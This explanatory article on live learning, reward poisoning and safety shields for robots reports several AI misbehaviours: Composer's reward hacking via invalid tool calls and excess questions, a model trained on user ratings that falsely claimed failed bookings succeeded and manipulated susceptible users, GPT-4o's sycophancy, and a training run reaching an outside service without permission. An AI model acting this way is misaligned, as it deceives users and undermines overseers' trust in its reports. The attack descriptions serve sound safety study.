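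According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), and the benefit came from fewer interruptions. If users had previously accepted 30% of suggestions, the number of rejected ones would have fallen by about 30%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error. They measure acceptance, not code quality, so an accepted suggestion counts as a success even if it contains a hidden bug.

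In March 2026 the company described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks by editing files and running commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all of the model's parameters and tests the new version. It releases that version if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

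Because each release is tested first, this is closer to a very fast series of between-mission updates than to untested live learning. It may be useful for machines whose missions last for days and whose operators have a reliable connection. A six-hour search would leave time for at most one such update.

The company compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. They do not give the number of users or the uncertainty in these figures, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the modest improvements are.

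### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. At first, the company discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these attempts never received a negative reward.

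This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then has an average reward of −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. An attempt discarded for an invalid call has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of zero. As genuine attempts become rarer, invalid calls make up a larger share of the model's behavior. The company fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

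In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward included no penalty for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when an instruction is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. The company noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. A search robot could develop the same habit if it lost reward for failed searches but not for asking its operator what to do.

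Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation but also more likely to be caught, because users who want to finish their work will object. Their two cases only partly support this, since the company found at least one of them through its own monitoring. The argument also depends on users being able to see the fault and disliking it, but some may enjoy a fault or cause it on purpose.

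### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft apologised and attributed the failure to a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability the company had overlooked.

Tay is only partly established as a case of live learning from hostile users, though writers often cite it as one. Some of its offensive posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft presented Tay as a program that would learn from conversations, but did not explain in its apology how those conversations changed later replies. Tay might have updated its parameters, which would be live learning. It might instead have stored users' phrases for reuse or responded to the text of the current conversation,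 both of which can happen with a frozen policy.

Tay is good evidence that hostile users can quickly find a way to control what a public system says, but poor evidence about how quickly they can corrupt a learned policy. For a machine on a mission, the difference between these two kinds of harm determines whether clearing its memory would be enough to repair it.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

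According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and by 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

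OpenAI had trained the model before the release, partly on past users' ratings, so this was equivalent to an update between missions, not live learning.

Users' ratings were one of several causes OpenAI named for the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The update added a reward based on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" clicks on earlier answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

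An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal a weight of $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.5(1-w)+0.9w>0.8(1-w)+0.4w,$$

that is, when $w$ is above 0.375. Below that weight, training favours honesty. Slightly above it, training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed. Experiments on training chatbots for users' approval have produced worse behaviour, including manipulation.

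The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

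The same could happen with a search robot whose operators rate its work. If engineers retrain it on those ratings and then test it by asking operators whether they prefer the new version, a robot that says rooms are empty with unjustified confidence may do well in both training and testing. For an independent check, engineers would have to place dummies in rooms and count how many the robot misses.

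OpenAI could restore its old model within about a day, but that could not undo anything people had done on the new model's advice. Tests before a release also do not protect anyone from what happens during training. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a training run had reached an outside service without permission, which is evidence that training connected to live networks can have effects outside the test.

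## Experiments on corrupted feedback, forgetting and surprised teammates

Restoring an old version of a model helps only after somebody has noticed that the new one is worse. If the feedback is false, the machine may appear to improve while it gets worse. Even with accurate feedback, training on the current task can erode skills the machine isn't using, or change its errors in ways its teammates don't expect. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in simulation, where they know the true rewards.

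### How a few false rewards change a preference

Suppose the search robot can reach the upper floor by the stairs, which works 80% of the time, or by a ramp, which works 60% of the time. After five attempts at each, it has recorded four successes on the stairs and three on the ramp, so it prefers the stairs. Then somebody changes two of the recorded successes on the stairs to failures. The robot's estimate for the stairs drops to 40%, and it switches to the ramp.

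From then on, the robot collects evidence almost only about the ramp. Its estimate for the ramp stays near 60%, while the false 40% for the stairs remains because the robot rarely uses them. About six uncorrupted results would raise the stairs estimate above the ramp's, since $(2+0.8\times6)/(5+6)\approx0.62$. But if the robot tries the stairs only once in 100 trips, collecting six results takes about 600 trips.

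*Reward poisoning* means deliberately corrupting the feedback a machine learns from. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) simulated it with two actions whose average rewards were 0.1 and 0. The attacker could see and change each reward before the learner received it, but did not know the true averages. The learner usually took the action with the better record and explored less and less often. It chose the worse action 6 times in 10,000 rounds without an attack and 9,994 times under attack. The attacker never changed the rewards for the worse action, so it falsified at most six rewards, all from the better action.

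A second learner was designed to favour actions it had tried less often. Under attack, it chose the better action only twice in 10 million rounds. The attacker left the reward from the first trial of each action unchanged, so it had to falsify only one reward. However, Jun and colleagues let the attacker change a reward by any amount. If an operator's ratings had to fall between −1 and 1, each false rating would do less damage, so an attacker would need more of them.

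### Attacks on larger learners

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked neural networks that were learning eight simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking. The attacker did not know the learning algorithm or how the environment worked, and changed the reward in 0.5% to 20% of the training steps. In most cases the learner's best policy was much worse than without the attack, though the attack did not have this effect on a few combinations of learner and task.

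Changing rewards at random moments usually did little harm. If a fault deducts 1 point from a random tenth of all rewards, every action loses 0.1 on average, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. However, if episodes vary in length, the deduction can make short episodes look better. The damaging attacks penalised only some actions. An accidental fault can do the same, for instance if the radio fails only in the basement and the software records each missing rating as a bad one.

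Longer training does not necessarily protect a learner from poisoned rewards. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an attack in which the number of altered rewards grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Leaving out other factors, that is 100 alterations in 10,000 episodes and 1,000 in a million, so the altered share falls from 1% to 0.1%. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) steered learners towards policies the attacker chose, again without knowing the algorithm or environment. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who meets a series of learners on the same task. In a fleet, such an attacker could use one robot to prepare an attack on the next.

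However, some tasks resist particular attacks. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that model rewards as a weighted sum of known features, and gives a test for whether an attacker can force a given policy on them with little tampering. Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and models reward as changing in a straight line with speed. Medium speed then always scores halfway between the other two, so it can never look better than both. To keep the robot at medium speed, an attacker would have to tamper with the rewards throughout training. But the attacker might need only a little tampering to make "fast" look best, which is probably worse. The guarantee also applies only to the learner's simplified description of the task.

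All of these attackers could already read and change the feedback, so the results show how much harm such access allows, but not how hard it would be to get access to a robot's radio link.

### Defences and what they cost

A robust learner is designed to limit the influence of any false reward. One method is to discard the highest and lowest results for each action and average the rest. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents a learner that tolerates a fair amount of corruption with almost no loss, even when the amount isn't known in advance. No method can remove the harm entirely. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) proves that if a learner performs as well as possible on uncorrupted data, its losses under attack must grow in proportion to the total corruption.

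*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) compared several learners that chose among five actions 500 times. Attackers could alter 40% of the rewards. The table gives each learner's regret, measured in true rewards. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | No attack | Fixed random error for each action | Attacker trained against this learner |
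|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Thompson sampling, robust version | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| Optimistic learner with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Neural network, trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The two robust versions of standard methods barely helped against a trained attacker. Training a network against simulated attackers helped a great deal, but when there was no attack this network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and it did no better against random errors. Its regret was also high, at 88.1, against attackers that adjusted to its behaviour during the test. Training against such attackers reduced this to 37.1, but in that comparison regret without an attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3. Designers therefore have to guess which kind of attacker the machine will meet.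 Nika, Singla and Radanovic prove in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* that against an attacker who learns, defences that ignore the structure of the attack fall steadily further behind the best defence.

Both networks in the table have frozen parameters and adapt through their context, so false feedback can mislead a robot even if it doesn't update its parameters during a mission. Clearing the robot's context would remove the false rewards, but also everything true it had recorded about the building.

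Engineers who retrain between missions have more time and can limit how much a few records influence the result. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by adding noise during training, which guarantees a minimum performance for a given number of corrupted records. In one simulated running task without any attack, the noise lowered the average reward from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on the amount added.

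### Telling malice from honest error

If an operator's mistakes are random, a designer who knows how often they happen can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning With Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes such errors with a *confusion matrix*, which lists how often each true reward turns into each observed one. Suppose 20% of good actions get a "bad" rating and 10% of bad actions get a "good" one. If the software counts "good" as 1.57 and "bad" as −1.29, good actions average 1 and bad ones average −1, which are their true rewards. This correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and an attacker has a strong incentive to change them.

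An attacker can mislead the robot by blocking genuine ratings, without forging any. If 80% of the ratings for the stairs are good and a jammer blocks three quarters of the good ones, the robot receives equal numbers of good and bad ratings. The stairs then look worse than a ramp with 60% good ratings.

Different checks reveal different causes:

| Cause | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
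| An outsider forges or alters a rating | Digital signature on each message | False ratings from an authorised or stolen console |
| Messages disappear | Number on each message, so that gaps show | Whether the cause is a wall or a jammer |
| A sensor sticks or drifts | Comparison with a different type of sensor | Smoke or heat that affects both |
| A person misjudges what happened | Second opinion or later inspection | A mistake that both people make because they see the same video |

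Robust learning rules don't identify what caused an extreme result. A trimmed average discards the result whether it came from an attacker, a broken sensor or a floor that really collapsed. A rescue robot using this rule could therefore discard its only report of a collapse, which may be the most important information it gathered on the mission.

### False sensor readings

A false sensor reading can do damage twice, because the robot acts on it and later learns from it. Suppose a robot drives fast over ten dry floors and ten wet ones. It slips on six of the wet floors and none of the dry ones. If glare makes its camera report half of the wet floors as dry, the robot treats five wet floors as dry when it drives onto them. Its record then shows 15 "dry" floors with three slips, so it learns that it slips on 20% of dry floors.

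Engineers can repair the belief by fixing the camera and recomputing the probabilities from the readings they still trust. But a live learner has also changed its parameters, which stay wrong after someone cleans the lens. To correct the parameters, engineers have to restore an older policy or retrain without the bad records. To retrain, they need to know when the glare began.

Deliberate attacks of this kind change what the learner sees without changing the world or the true reward. Xu and colleagues distinguish them from reward poisoning because they exploit the way small changes to an input can greatly change a neural network's output. A defence that examines only rewards would find nothing unusual in the record of the wet floors, since all three slips really happened.

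### Models that learn to manipulate their users

Feedback can also mislead a learner when nobody intends harm, if some people reward the wrong behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations, received ratings and trained on them. The conversations covered emotional support, advice on risky decisions, political questions and travel bookings.

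Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the reservation software failed, but users couldn't see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to report falsely that the booking had succeeded. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted such encouragement. The same happened with other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

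In one version of the support task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating nearly everyone else properly. Training favours this behaviour because it can earn a slightly higher average reward. Suppose honest advice earns 0.8 from most users and 0.4 from the susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement earns 0 from most users and 1 from the susceptible ones. Honest advice to everyone then averages 0.792, harmful encouragement to everyone averages 0.02, and harmful encouragement to only the susceptible users averages 0.804. The gain over honest advice is only 0.012, but continued training can still push the model towards it.

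Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Even without these remedies, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse on the public tests than before training.

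The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users susceptible, so the experiment cannot show how common susceptible people are. It does show that a model can learn through training to find a weakness in a small minority of users without instructions to look for it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on ratings made models better at misleading human judges about factual and coding answers. The GPT-4o update of 2025 was a milder case with real users, though the ratings were only one of its likely causes.

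The support task used 76,800 different starting points for conversations, far more than one rescue mission could supply. This problem is more likely to arise in an update that pools ratings from hundreds of missions. If one operator in fifty always approves a quick "room empty" report, a robot that knows who is on duty could learn to search less carefully on that operator's shifts.

### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

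In *catastrophic forgetting*, a network gets worse at an old task as it trains on a new one, because the two tasks share parameters. Suppose a robot sets its speed to $w_1$ in corridors and $w_1+w_2$ on stairs. With $w_1=1.0$ and $w_2=-0.7$ metres per second, it drives at 1.0 in corridors and 0.3 on stairs. An hour of feedback in long corridors raises $w_1$ to 1.5. The robot now takes the stairs at 0.8 metres per second, although nobody gave it feedback about stairs. Training on a mixture of old and new records reduces the problem, provided the robot can store enough old ones.

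*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in the ability to learn anything new. The standard evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in succession, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which only weighs and adds up its inputs.

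They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the ground every 2 million steps. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned well before the first change and then did worse after each one. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most units in the network had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing.

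At ten steps per second, 20 million steps take 23 days, so a network that starts fresh is unlikely to collapse like this during a six-hour search. The collapse might happen in a robot that keeps training the same network from one mission to the next. Its operators could easily miss the decline, because the robot would still perform familiar tasks and have trouble only when conditions changed.

Several remedies work in these experiments. A penalty on large weights helped in many cases, although it kept the walking robot's weights too small for it to settle on good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues got the best results with *continual backpropagation*, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. Some popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep linear networks keep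 their plasticity but can represent only simple patterns, and looks for a design between linear and nonlinear networks. The cause is still under study, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations ranging from inactive units to the curvature of the error surface.

Dohare and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and note that a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Large pretrained models may behave differently. The 2026 experiments by Korniak and colleagues suggest that pretrained robot policies can still forget. But those experiments ran for only ten rounds, and the live learning on 16 robots lasted four hours, so both were too short to reveal a slow loss of plasticity.

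### When a more accurate machine makes a worse team

A machine can become more accurate and still make its team perform worse, if people have learned when to trust the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with online workers playing a game. A program called Marvin told them whether an object was defective. They could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or work out the correct answer for no gain. Because the true answers were random, players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, only where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

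Marvin, a program that judged objects, was right 80% of the time. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers updated it to be right 85% of the time. For some players, the updated version made no new kinds of errors, and these teams did better than teams that got no update. For others, it began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly, and these teams did worse than teams that kept the less accurate version.

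This can happen because of the payoffs. In 100 rounds, a player who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails accepts 80 correct answers and earns \$3.20. Suppose the new version makes 15 errors, all on objects where the player has learned to trust Marvin. The player still accepts 80 answers, but 65 are right and 15 are wrong, so the player earns $65\times0.04-15\times0.16=0.20$ dollars. If the 15 errors were all among the 20 errors the player already expected, the earnings would stay at \$3.20 and could rise to \$3.40 as the player learned that the other five answers were now correct.

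Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example it is $65/80$, or about 81%. Ordinary retraining can do much worse. When they retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital on 5,000 cases instead of 200, its accuracy measure rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 40%. They propose adding a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

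$$L_c=L+\lambda\,\mathbf 1[h_1(x)=y]\,L.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the old model $h_1$ gave the correct answer $y$ for case $x$, and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=1$, an error on a case that the old model got right counts twice. In tests on predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably more.

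The penalty suits updates between missions, when engineers have the old model and a set of cases with known answers. A robot learning during a search has few such cases. Players in the game also saw the result of every decision within seconds, whereas a rescue operator may not learn for days that the robot missed someone. Suppose the robot has always struggled on stairs but handled doorways well, so its operator watches it on the stairs and talks to the medical team while it goes through doorways. After the operator has taken over on the stairs a dozen times, the robot handles them better but has started to misjudge doorways, where the operator still isn't watching.

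## Tests of safeguards that restrict what a learning machine may do

A separate program can check a robot's every action wherever the robot is, whereas an operator watching the stairs cannot stop a newly learned mistake at a doorway. Some safeguards of this kind limit harm only on average, while others block individual actions. All rely on a model of the machine and its surroundings.

### Four designs

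The loosest design is the *constrained decision process*. It gives the learner a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$ at each step, and limits the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Suppose each fall has a cost of 1 and the limit $d$ is 0.02 per mission. A policy meets this limit if the robot always falls in two buildings out of 100 and never falls in the other 98. Without a model of the costs, the robot also has to fall a few times to learn what causes falls. When the state is hidden, the planner must also average the cost over its belief about the state. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) adds that safety and reward can conflict if one search handles both, because safety often requires fast reactions while reward benefits from planning further ahead.

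A *shield* blocks individual actions. Designers compute it from a safety model, which lists the possible states, everything each action could lead to and the states to avoid. A state is safe only if some action keeps the machine among safe states whatever happens, and the shield permits only such actions. If the model includes everything that can happen, the machine never enters a state it should avoid, even while it is learning.

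A *control barrier function* suits machines that move continuously. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and a filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h.$$

For a drone flying towards a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall minus a margin of half a metre. With $\gamma=1$ per second, the drone may approach at 2 m/s when $h$ is 2 metres and at 0.2 m/s when $h$ is 0.2 metres, and must stop when $h$ reaches zero. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one. The drone then never crosses the boundary if the equations of motion are correct and the motors can carry out the commands.

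In *run-time assurance*, a monitor checks the machine as it operates and intervenes if necessary. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers and updating control software safely while a system runs.

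Suppose the search robot's backup controller brakes at 1 m/s² and the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to react. At 1 m/s the robot travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch at least 0.6 metres before an edge. This calculation depends on a model of the brakes but not on the policy, so it stays valid if the policy changes during the mission.

Filters can cause chattering, in which commands alternate rapidly, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). A Simplex monitor, which switches to a backup controller, avoids this but can switch far too early if engineers have certified that controller for only a small range of states. Jäger and colleagues choose among several backup controllers depending on the context, and report that their robot controller remained safe when they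 deliberately introduced faults.

### A corridor or a stairwell

Suppose the search robot reaches an opening in thick smoke and cannot tell whether a corridor or a stairwell lies ahead. It can safely drive forward in a corridor but would fall down a stairwell. Stopping, reversing and scanning are safe in both cases.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, base their shield on the *belief support*, the set of all states that are still possible, however unlikely. For the search robot, this set contains both the corridor and the stairwell, so the shield blocks driving forward even if the chance of a stairwell is one in a million. The robot can still stop or reverse, but neither advances the search. If a fire then cuts off the way back, stopping and reversing become dangerous too, and the robot has no permitted action left.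 Carr and colleagues prevent such deadlocks by also keeping the machine out of states from which it could not reach its goal safely. This would work for the search robot only if the safety model included the fire.

Gathering information can solve the problem. Suppose the robot points a depth camera at the floor and gets a reading of "flat", which is impossible in a stairwell. That reading removes the stairwell from the set of possible locations, so the shield permits the robot to drive on. Similarly, in one of Carr and colleagues' simulations, the shield blocked two moves and the agent scanned the whole grid instead.

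Real sensors make mistakes. If the camera reports "flat" in even 1% of stairwells, a stairwell remains possible after any number of flat readings, so a shield that permits only actions certain to be safe never lets the robot through. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, show that such a shield may be too cautious to be usable. Their own shield permits an action if it is safe with at least a stated probability. Engineers can only estimate a sensor's error rates from a limited number of tests, so Scarbro and Mangal compute a range for each rate and assume the worst combination within those ranges.

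Suppose a corridor and a stairwell are equally likely at first. In tests, the camera reported "flat" in 95 of 100 corridors and 5 of 100 stairwells. With the 95% confidence intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use, the true rate is at least 88.7% for corridors and at most 11.3% for stairwells.

| "Flat" readings in a row | Probability of a corridor if the test rates are exact | Lowest probability within the intervals |
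|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

A shield that requires 99% lets the robot drive on after two readings if the rates are exact, or after three if it must allow for uncertainty in them. This assumes that errors are independent, as did the earlier calculation with two alarms.

Risk accumulates over a mission, so the designer has to choose a stricter threshold for longer missions. For a 95% chance of getting past 50 openings, the shield must require about a 99.9% chance of getting past each one, which takes a fourth reading in this example.

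Scarbro and Mangal's calculations are too slow for the largest of their four test problems. A faster version uses sampling but has no proof of safety.

### Whether learners come to depend on the safeguard

Carr and colleagues tested their shield on six simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid without running out of fuel or meeting a patrolling robot. In each task, the agent learned over 5,000 attempts and could break the safety rule at most once per attempt. In some runs, they removed the shield after the first 1,000 attempts, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table shows averages over the six tasks for one learning algorithm.

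| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zero violation counts confirm the theorem, but they don't show how accurate a shield would be in a real building, because its model correctly listed every possible move in the simulator. The sudden switch-off shows that the agents had relied on the shield to prevent mistakes they had never learned to avoid. Removing the shield gradually taught them most of what they needed but allowed 27 violations. That may be acceptable where a violation is only inconvenient, but not where it destroys the robot.

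The shield often helped the agents learn by preventing early crashes. In a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. But a shield does not guide the agent to its goal. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, a shielded agent that moved at random succeeded only 8% of the time. The shield could also be too restrictive for a short mission. When attempts in the fuel task were very short, unshielded agents sometimes did better because they kept going at the risk of running out of fuel, while the shield made the others go back to recharge.

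Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined dependence on safeguards more systematically in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, with several kinds of run-time assurance and ten random seeds for each combination. They then tested every agent with the safeguard on and off, and found that agents sometimes become dependent on it.

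In two-dimensional docking, one set of agents trained with a Simplex monitor that predicted whether the backup controller could still keep the spacecraft safe. They docked in 92% of tests with the monitor on and 34% with it off. Adding a small penalty for each intervention during training narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the same penalty did equally well with the monitor on or off. Agents in the same group also differed by random seed, so an engineer could not tell whether a particular agent depended on the monitor without testing it with the monitor off.

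Docking rates can hide the dependence that matters most for safety. The next table covers the same two-dimensional task with a Simplex monitor that used a predefined safe region. The task's only rules were speed limits.

| How the agents trained | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps over a speed limit with the monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
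| No monitor, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Monitor's corrections recorded as the agent's own actions | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Agents that trained with the monitor but without a penalty docked almost as often when the monitor was off, but they were speeding two thirds of the time. They had learned to dock but not to keep to the speed limit, because the monitor had enforced it during training. Agents that trained with both the monitor and a penalty learned to dock and to keep to the limit. A penalty for speeding also worked without a monitor, but those agents had to break the limit during training to learn it, which is too dangerous for a robot near a stairwell.

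The last row suggests a risk for robots that learn from operator takeovers. In that row, a correction is recorded as if the agent had chosen it. HIL-SERL stores an operator's actions in a similar way, but the algorithm in this table assumes that all actions come from its own policy.

In *CBF-RL* (2025), agents trained with a barrier filter did well with the filter on and much worse without it, while agents that also received a safety reward did not need the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead trains policies to work with a filter that stays on permanently. This is reasonable if the filter is reliable, but if its computer fails during a search, the robot is left with a policy that never learned to act safely on its own.

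Hamilton and colleagues gave their agents the full state and restarted them after a crash, so the results do not show how agents come to depend on a monitor that receives only part of the state.

### Physical machines and changing conditions

Several groups have tested safeguards on real machines, mostly small ones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested a filter in simulation and on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. The filter predicts the machine's motion and corrects unsafe commands. With it active during training, the learner broke no safety limits, needed less experience and performed better afterwards. The filter also returned the learner to a safe state after each attempt, so learning still relied on resets, but no person had to carry them out.

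Changing conditions are harder to handle because they make the model wrong. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines a barrier filter with small neural networks that learn during the flight how the drone's real motion differs from the standard equations. Suppose wind could push a drone towards a wall at up to 1 m/s. At $h=2$ metres, a fixed filter must allow for the full 1 m/s and limit the drone's own speed to 1 m/s. If the networks estimate the push at 0.2 m/s, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s, the limit rises to 1.7 m/s.

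To bound the error, Pan and colleagues compare the current model's predictions with measurements it has not trained on, giving recent measurements more weight. They set the bound so that a chosen share of the errors falls below it, a technique called *conformal prediction*. When the wind changes, the errors grow and the filter becomes stricter before the networks have adapted. The filter checks commands 100 times a second, while the error bound updates 10 times a second and the model updates twice a second.

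Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The drone needed no training flights, whereas Neural-Fly had needed 12 minutes of flight data. The safety filter's guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and only if the forces and the drone's motion change smoothly. In simulations, the team aimed for a bound that would hold just 60% of the time. A designer could choose 99%, but the filter would then keep the drone further from obstacles.

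In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues apply a similar idea to hidden properties such as friction. Their shield infers these properties from recent motion and blocks actions it predicts will be unsafe. They have tested it only in simulation, and their theorem bounds the average safety violation per step, which is too weak a guarantee when a single fall ends the mission.

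### Checks on the update itself

Engineers can also restrict how a policy changes. The simplest way is to limit which parameters may change. APPL, for example, learned only a planner's settings. Pan and colleagues let learning change only the model of the disturbance, not the rule for keeping a distance. Flights and robot trials support both designs, but only for the kinds of change their designers expected.

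Another option is to test the updated policy before it takes control. In *shadow mode*, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the new policy receives the same observations as the current one and records what it would have done, while the current policy continues to act. This adds no physical risk, but it tests the new policy only in situations that the current one reaches. If the new policy would have turned left at a junction where the current one turned right, nobody finds out what it would have done next. Judging whether the recorded actions would have been safe also requires a safety model.

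Suppose the search robot makes one decision per second and the candidate proposes no harmful action during a six-hour search. Even if the 21,600 decisions were independent, this result would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of harmful proposals above about 1 in 7,200 decisions, or three per search.

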